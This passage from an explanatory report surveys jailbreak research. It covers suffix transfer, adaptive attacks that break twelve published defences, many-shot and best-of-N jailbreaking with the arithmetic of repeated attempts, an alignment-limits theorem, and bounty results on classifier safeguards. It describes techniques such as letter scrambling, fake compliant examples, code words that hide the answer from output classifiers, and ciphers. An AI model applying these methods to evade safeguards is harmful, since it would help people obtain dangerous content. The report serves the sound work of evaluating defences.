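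Experimental evidence now supports the first explanation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained one open model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks made for the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, although its training included none of that model's answers to harmful requests. The experiment covered only three pairs of models, but it changed the similarity between them directly, which makes it stronger evidence than a correlation. In a comparison of 20 open models, jailbreaks of many kinds transferred more predictably between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. This result also fits the second explanation, since models could become similar without one copying the other.

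Researchers have also studied what a suffix does inside a model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They measured each model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. Suffixes that pushed the activity further away from refusal were more likely to work on other requests and other models. Similarity in meaning between two requests mattered much less. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that the most universal suffixes dominate the information the model draws on just before it starts to reply. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attack's success, with little loss of usefulness.

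These accounts are compatible. A suffix may work by weakening a model's internal refusal signal, and it may transfer because two models represent that signal in similar ways. If so, developers cannot rely on keeping a model secret to protect it from attacks built on public models, but those attacks should work less well the more the secret model's training differs from that of the public ones.

### Suffixes since 2023

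A fixed suffix is easy to block once a developer has seen it. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. *AmpleGCG* (2024) addressed this weakness by training a model to generate many suffixes, which are harder to block than one.

GCG has also become less effective on newer models. When Tan and colleagues ran it directly on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it succeeded on only 4% of AdvBench requests and about 12% of harmful coding requests. They used fewer than a tenth as many tests per suffix as Zou and colleagues, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

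Transfer to leading closed models has nearly disappeared in at least one setting. Hofer and colleagues took injections that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The injections succeeded in less than 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and roughly 22 to 36% on larger Qwen models. The researchers included only cases where the attack had worked on the original model, so weak starting attacks don't explain the low figures.

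Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, show that gradient-based suffix search can still work. They ran many short searches instead of one long one and continued the most promising. Suffixes found on Llama 2 worked on 80 to 84% of requests to a later version of GPT-3.5, and on 47 to 57% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google released in 2025. Ordinary GCG reached 45% on Flash-Lite. Neither target is a frontier model, but companies use small models in many products.

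Other kinds of fixed attack now rarely succeed against the best models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports tests of ready-made disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, on two Anthropic models. They succeeded in 0.17% of almost 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and in 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An attack that rewrote its prompts in response to the model's replies succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

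Anyone who had tested Opus 4.8 only with the ready-made disguises would have concluded that it was almost impossible to jailbreak.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A static evaluation tests a defence on existing attacks, such as a published list of jailbreaks. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker studies or probes the defence and changes the attack until it works. By 2025 most researchers who proposed defences for language models were testing them statically, or with general methods such as GCG that they had not adjusted to the defence.

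In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers reported attack success rates close to zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

It used four kinds of attack. The first was gradient search. In the second, a language model proposed attacks and learned from their scores. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most successful attempts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the team chose whichever automated method seemed most likely to work.

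| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction, tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
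| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text with a separate model | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

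The rows do not rank the defences, because the team used each defence's own type of test. The contrast is clearer with the static results, where a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

Most of these defences failed because their developers had tuned them on examples that the new attacks did not resemble. Refusal training can fail for the same reason. Image recognition researchers had already met this problem with adversarial examples (the term, also used in Article 15 of the AI Act, for inputs altered to make a model err). They repeatedly published defences that others soon broke with variations of known attacks.

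### What a passed test can establish

A defence that its developers have tested only on known attacks has not been shown to be robust. The failure of a thousand attacks does not prove that others will fail, and it is only weak evidence about new attacks if the developer built the defence using attacks similar to those it was tested on.

A low static score may not even be due to the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a standard set of injections succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore appear excellent when tested on that model with those attacks.

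Later studies support the distinction, although the size of the gap varies. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), an adaptive jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time on an unprotected AI agent and 97.9% of the time after the researchers added Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested three of the 12 defences, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on a small Qwen model. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time, far more often than static attacks but well below the rates Nasr and colleagues had achieved. The models and attacks differed, so the lower figure is not evidence that the defences had improved.

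An adaptive test can also miss weaknesses. In part of their study, Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with the human competitors on the same scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. AutoDojo's adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one, mainly against defences that were already weak. Surviving an adaptive test is stronger evidence that a defence works than surviving a static test, but how much stronger depends on the attackers' skill and effort.

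Not all defences have been tested against adaptive attacks. Some newer designs use controls outside the model to restrict what an AI agent may do, so that an injected instruction has less effect even if the model follows it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most of the evidence for these designs still comes from static benchmarks. They may well prove stronger, since they rely less on a model recognising an attack.

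Adaptive testing is becoming easier as AI agents learn to do it. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised search methods that succeeded on up to 80% of weapons-related requests against an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI, while existing methods succeeded on less than 50%. Against a version of MetaSecAlign, the agents' methods succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for existing methods. The agents mostly recombined known techniques, and only an attacker with the target model's weights can use their methods.

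### From an open model to a monitored product

An attacker can realistically be assumed to have a model's weights only if the model is open-weight. A customer of a closed chatbot sees its replies, but usually not how close a message came to triggering a filter. Several of the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* used more information than that. For example, when Nasr and colleagues attacked the four filters, their program received each filter's confidence score after every attempt.

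Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker this advantage. Security researchers commonly assume that attackers know how a defence works and have plenty of computing power, because a defence that relies on attackers' ignorance may fail as soon as someone learns how it works. The assumption suits a study of whether a defence can fail, but a provider can infer little from such a study about how much time or money a real attacker would need, which Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure.

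They also attacked the defences mainly one at a time. Most of the 12 were research prototypes or freely available tools, and none was the full set of safeguards around a leading chatbot. The team reported that combining several filters did not stop its attacks, though it still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But account bans would interrupt a search that needs thousands of attempts, unless the attacker had many accounts or could do most of the searching on another model.

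Closed models can still be attacked when suffixes transfer poorly, because some automated attacks need only the model's replies. Hofer and colleagues used one language model to write injections and refine them based on GPT-5's responses. The best version succeeded in 4.7% of attempts. Across four separate searches, the method succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks, which suggests that repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed.

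Franco's attacks on Anthropic's models also used only the models' replies, and most of the successful ones took no more than two rewrites. Attacks that short leave little for account monitoring to detect. Franco accessed the models through an API and did not reproduce the filters and monitoring of a finished product. He expected those safeguards to lower the success rates further.

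## Many-shot jailbreaking and repeated attempts

Some attacks rely on quantity and need neither the model's weights nor a cleverly disguised request. The attacker either fills one prompt with a lot of text or sends the same request thousands of times with small changes. With formulas fitted to both methods, researchers can estimate how much a defence slows an attacker down.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

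A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a user gives the model twenty English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, the model will usually reply with the French translation.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges, called "shots", in which an assistant answers requests it should refuse, and puts the real request at the end. In the bookshop example, the customer would paste in hundreds of made-up exchanges in which the chatbot gives away the endings of other novels.

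The attack became practical once models could read long prompts. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a model could take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023, and some could take in a million or more a little over a year later. The full study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. In a test of harmful personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models.

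The examples did not have to be about the same subject as the final request, as long as they were varied. An attacker therefore does not need to already have the kind of information they want.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples followed a power law:

−E[log *P*] = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and E is the average over many requests. The left side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. *C* sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly it becomes more likely as examples are added, and *K* is the part of the left side that remains however long the prompt becomes.

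Harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions followed the same kind of curve. This suggests that the jailbreak and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, developers may find it hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context learning. Larger models learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer.

### Moving the curve and flattening it

In the formula, safety training might raise *C*, so that the attack starts with a lower chance of success, or lower α, so that each extra example helps the attack less. The table compares these effects using invented numbers for one request, with *K* set to zero. The original model has *C* = 8 and α = 0.5.

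| Examples | Original model | *C* doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

An attacker can cancel the doubling of *C* by using four times as many examples, although the doubling looks like an enormous improvement with a single example. To cancel the halving of α and get back to 61%, the attacker would need more than 65,000 examples instead of 256.

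Anil and colleagues found that both ordinary safety training and training aimed at this attack mainly raised *C* and left α almost unchanged. A developer who tested only short prompts would have seen a clear improvement, although long prompts still jailbroke the model. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked much better. With 205 examples and requests about deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding a written warning before and after the user's text reduced this to 2%, while adding examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on ordinary users for later work. The warning might do worse against an adaptive attack, as two prompt-based defences did in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

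Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) challenged the finding about training in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They combined two defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One removed the special markers that identify the speaker, so the attacker had to use makeshift labels. The other trained the model on attacks followed by proper refusals. Together the defences greatly flattened the curve, and training almost eliminated the jailbreaks at the longest prompts tested.

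The difference may come from the length of the attacks used in training. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten shots, and Ackerman and Panickssery on attacks of up to 65. However, Ackerman and Panickssery used prompts of only about 8,000 tokens. For one set of requests, they projected that jailbreaks would return at roughly 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which many current models can easily process.

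### Newer long-context models

Later experiments suggest that a prompt's length can weaken refusals even when its content is harmless. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly open-weight Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. On the Llama models, harmless examples and meaningless filler text worked at least as well as harmful examples. A filter that looks for harmful examples would miss such prompts.

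The attack's success rate peaked in fairly short prompts, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. But these experiments also included an instruction meant to make the model misbehave. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length, so length was only part of the explanation.

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025), surrounding a harmful request with long, harmless text on the same subject raised the success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 23% to 29% on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many-shot jailbreaking reached 45% on Llama and 50% on Gemini.

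Some leading models have resisted many-shot jailbreaking better. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a 100-shot prompt succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that reason before they answer may have a further advantage. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason reduced the attack success rate towards zero in many cases, with important exceptions. The attacks included many-shot jailbreaking, according to VentureBeat.

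These models are all at least 18 months old. The vulnerability persisted after the 2024 study, but these results do not show how well a many-shot prompt would work on the frontier models of late 2026.

### Thousands of small variations

Best-of-N jailbreaking requires even less skill. A program makes random changes to a harmful request, such as changing capitalization or scrambling some letters, while keeping it readable. It sends the altered request, checks the answer, and repeats the process until the model complies or the program reaches its limit of *N* attempts.

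Hughes and colleagues tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 harmful requests. They counted a request as successful if at least one answer contained relevant harmful information, even if the answer was incomplete. By that measure, 89% of the requests succeeded on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. The method also worked with requests in images and speech.

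Many requests needed far fewer than 10,000 attempts. The program jailbroke GPT-4o on about half the requests with 100 attempts each, at a cost of $9.

In tests of 500 attempts on three leading models, randomly changing the request each time succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending it unchanged. Yet Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern in which changes succeeded. When they sent a successful text prompt again, it worked only about 30% of the time. A model normally picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time, so most of the program's successes depended on chance as well as wording.

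The success rate again followed a rough power law:

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

ASR is the share of requests broken within *N* attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published ASR is 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Fitting the curve to those two points gives a *b* of about 0.28 and an ASR of 62% at 1,000 attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the last. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the final result, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

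The two attacks also work well together. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain best-of-N needed about 6,000 attempts to succeed on 74% of requests, but only 274 with a many-shot prompt in front of each request. Shah and colleagues found that an attacker with a large enough computing budget did better by lengthening the prompt than by making more attempts with a short one.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

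Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
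| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

A model that refuses a request 99.9% of the time will probably answer it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and almost certainly in 5,000. If the developer makes the model answer one-tenth as often, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success.

Real results do not follow this formula closely. If every request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been equally easy to break, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.5% per attempt. The program would then have broken over 99% of the requests after 1,000 attempts, but it had actually broken only 78% after 10,000.

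The main reason is that some requests are much harder than others. Suppose there are 100 requests, of which ten each succeed in 1% of attempts and ninety never succeed. The average chance per attempt is 0.1%, so the formula predicts that 63% of the requests will succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 10%, and more attempts would not raise it.

The same caution applies to newer models. The ready-made disguises that Franco tried on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.17% of attempts. If that chance applied equally to every request, 1,000 attempts at each would succeed at least once on about 82% of requests. If the successes were concentrated in a few requests, the share would be much lower.

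Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made the formula more realistic by giving each request its own probability of success. They assumed these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, *N*, which helps explain the pattern in best-of-N. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

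They also found that an attack's performance on one attempt can be a poor predictor of its performance over many. On GPT-4.1-mini, random variation did worse than another attack on the first attempt but was doing better by the fifteenth.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law itself. In experiments on small open models, the exponent changed as the number of attempts grew, and the share of requests for which every attempt had failed eventually fell faster than a fixed power law would predict. This would fit Hughes and colleagues' results, since their forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. If Biroli is right, a provider that extrapolates from a short test may underestimate how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

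Attempts on a single request may not be independent either. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate for *N* attempts means little unless the attempts really differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 1,000 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

It also matters whether the attacker needs one success or many. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes success on at least one attempt from success on every attempt. A prompt that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of working all five times. Best-of-N is therefore better suited to extracting a single answer than to a long project where every step must work, unless the attacker can keep retrying each step.

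Errors in judging the answers also accumulate. A judge that wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful will report a false success for 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unaltered requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50% with a stricter AI judge and to 42% in an informal manual review. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by reading every answer their automatic judge flagged.

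### Limits, bans and extra filters

An attacker whose account the provider closes after 50 attempts is much less likely to succeed than one with 10,000 free attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 4.9% chance of at least one success. The attacker would need 20 such accounts to get back to 63%. How much a ban helps therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the provider can recognise that one person is using several.

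A rate limit slows the attacker down without changing the odds of each attempt. At 50 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts would take 20 days. If the provider notices the attempts and fixes the weakness on the fifth day, the attacker will have made only 250, with a 22% chance that at least one succeeded. Thousands of scrambled versions of one request should be easy to notice, but only if the provider is looking for them.

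A second filter can lower each attempt's chance of success. Suppose that a classifier misses one harmful answer in a hundred, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the main model's. The chance of success per attempt then falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 1%. The benefit will be smaller if the same odd wording gets past both the model and the classifier.

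Hughes and colleagues' headline figures do not reflect all of these obstacles. Their program could make as many attempts as it needed, and they switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because an attacker would do the same. Some providers don't let customers switch off their filters.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model still has some probability of showing, even if training has made that behaviour, such as giving harmful answers, very unlikely.

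They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad source has a small weight *w*. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and the bad source's average score is never above some negative number γ. The two sources must also remain distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence drawn from the bad source must, on average, multiply the odds of that source by at least *e*^β, where *e* is about 2.72.

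The theorem guarantees that some prompt will bring the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is any small margin. The required length, in sentences, is at most about:

(1/β) × (log(1/*w*) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Suppose that the bad source starts with a weight of one in a million, and that each sentence is ten times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. After six sentences, the two sources are about equally likely. After eight, the bad source has a weight of about 99%. For a margin of 0.01, the formula gives nine sentences. If the developer made the bad source's starting weight a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

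Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original began to behave the same way after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. But being disagreeable is very different from explaining how to make a weapon, and the trained copy was only a stand-in for a bad source inside the model.

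### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only if the model contains a separate bad source that a prompt can strengthen, so a non-zero probability of bad behaviour is not enough by itself. For example, a chatbot might insert a rude sentence once in a million, at random and regardless of the earlier text. No prompt could make the rudeness more likely, but repeated attempts would still eventually produce it.

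Many-shot jailbreaking suggests that real models meet the condition for some behaviours, because harmful examples make further harmful answers more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery found flatter curves, which suggests that training can weaken this effect, at least within the prompt lengths they tested. Researchers would have to measure whether the condition holds for a particular dangerous skill in a particular model.

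The theorem also covers only the model's next sentence, so it does not guarantee a long, accurate answer. No prompt can extract knowledge that a model lacks. The theorem also does not give an outsider a practical way to find the prompt, because the proof draws sentences from the bad source, which an attacker cannot access directly. However, the experiment with the disagreeable copy shows that a substitute for that source sometimes works.

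For a layered product, the largest gap is that the proof covers only a model with fixed parameters and the text it receives, not the classifiers and account bans around the model, or later repairs. Wolf and colleagues themselves suggest that limiting the length of prompts could protect a model in theory. A prompt that beats the whole product would have to bring out the behaviour and get past every other layer, and the theorem does not show that such a prompt always exists.

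The product as a whole also turns text into text, so the theorem could apply to it, but only if the assumptions hold for the combined system. The theorem requires an output to have a probability above zero, and a filter that blocks that output every time reduces its probability to zero.

The evidence that attackers can defeat layered products therefore comes from experiments, such as UK AISI's. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which the company's deployed classifiers stopped many, but not all, of 28 jailbreaks. Such experiments can also measure how much effort an attack takes, which matters for whether a system has the "appropriate level" of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

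## Public bounty challenges

Companies also estimate how much effort an attack takes by paying outsiders to attempt one. A bounty can attract more people than a government institute employs, but a bounty that nobody wins is hard to interpret. Anthropic has run bounties on its Constitutional Classifiers, both with and without a winner, and has published unusually full details.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

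Developers of a Constitutional Classifier begin with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what it should allow and what it should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic turns the rules into training data. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. Software translates these texts, rephrases them and rewrites them to imitate known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results and on a separate collection of ordinary requests, which teaches them what not to block. If a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate examples for it.

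One classifier checks inputs and another checks outputs. After every token the model writes, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Running them increased compute use by 23.7%. They blocked harmless questions about chemistry more often than average, so they affected chemists and students more than other users.

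Some of the prompts used techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the training data. But this was still a static test.

### The private bounty and the public challenge

Human attackers had already spent two months trying to jailbreak an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

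None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report answered more than five.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. This high refusal rate made it harder to jailbreak, but also unusable as a product.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get past its classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons arranged as levels. No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's jailbreak borderline, partly because that entrant had to supply parts of the last answer. The most successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and harmless code words.

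| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grading during the contest |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Faster feedback probably helped the public win, because participants could learn at once whether an answer was detailed enough. They did not win by working longer. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they were detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and repaired weaknesses. The questions and the system differed too, so it is impossible to tell from the two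 contests which change mattered most.

The private bounty also exposed problems outside the classifiers. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The best attackers mostly exploited the grading, either by asking milder versions of the questions or by obtaining very long answers, which earned points because of their length.

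The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks. He thought a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter goal because a novice needs reliable help with most steps of a complicated process and cannot check the answers. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This argument is reasonable for novices, but Willison's objection holds for an expert who is stuck on a single step and needs only one answer.

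### What the successor system changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in a code that the output classifier could not interpret because it never saw the question. In the bookshop example, the customer might assign a colour to each suspect and ask for the murderer's colour. The output classifier would see only the answer "blue", which looks harmless on its own.

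Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, so Anthropic added a cheap first check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. It adds almost no computation because the model already produces that activity. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

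Bounty participants attacked each version. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Computing overhead (old design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
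| Old design | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The old design in this table is a later build than the prototype, with thresholds set to refuse far fewer harmless requests. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in it and none in the prototype. This is a strong reason to check how much a system refuses before crediting it for having no known jailbreaks.

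Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. This version clearly uses less compute than its predecessors, but it is less certain that it is more secure than the two before it. One, two and five successful attacks are too few to rank the three versions, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some rounds.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find one, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result therefore depended on the participants and their tools as well as on the classifiers.

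Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that disguised its output. UK AISI's jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy far less. Cunningham and colleagues warned, based on the difference between their own two attacks, that somebody could probably find one that reduces accuracy less.

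### Bounties for newer models

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks on biological and chemical questions. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), was a ten-level challenge for ChatGPT Agent that opened in July 2025. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get them with several prompts.

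In its April 2026 contest for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the contest covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding tool. In July, OpenAI announced that the programme would continue indefinitely as a private one, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

OpenAI did not report in that announcement whether anyone had won, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put every prompt, answer and finding under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI doubled the reward because nobody had won it or to attract better attackers. The winning prompt has to work on every question in a fresh chat without triggering moderation, so an attack that builds up over a conversation would apparently not earn the top prize.

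Before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic published the result of an external bounty. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and outside red-teaming organisations then failed too, according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. However, Anthropic acknowledged that UK AISI had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. VKTR reported that Anthropic also conceded that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes breaking its cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

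Those safeguards follow the design of the final Constitutional Classifiers, with a probe followed by a second classifier. When they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions and accepted that some of the blocked requests would be harmless. That rate could be many times the 0.05% refused by the final Constitutional Classifiers, although the first figure counts sessions and the second counts requests, and Fable 5's users usually still get an answer. Fable 5's result, like the prototype's, came partly from blocking a broad range of requests.

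The safeguards can take many turns to act. On ExploitBench's exploit-development tasks, without any jailbreak, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

Soon after the launch, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that another model had produced some of them, while the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic judged the outputs by whether they would help someone cause harm. People who count any answer to a request the model should have refused will find many more jailbreaks.

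### Gray Swan's agent competitions

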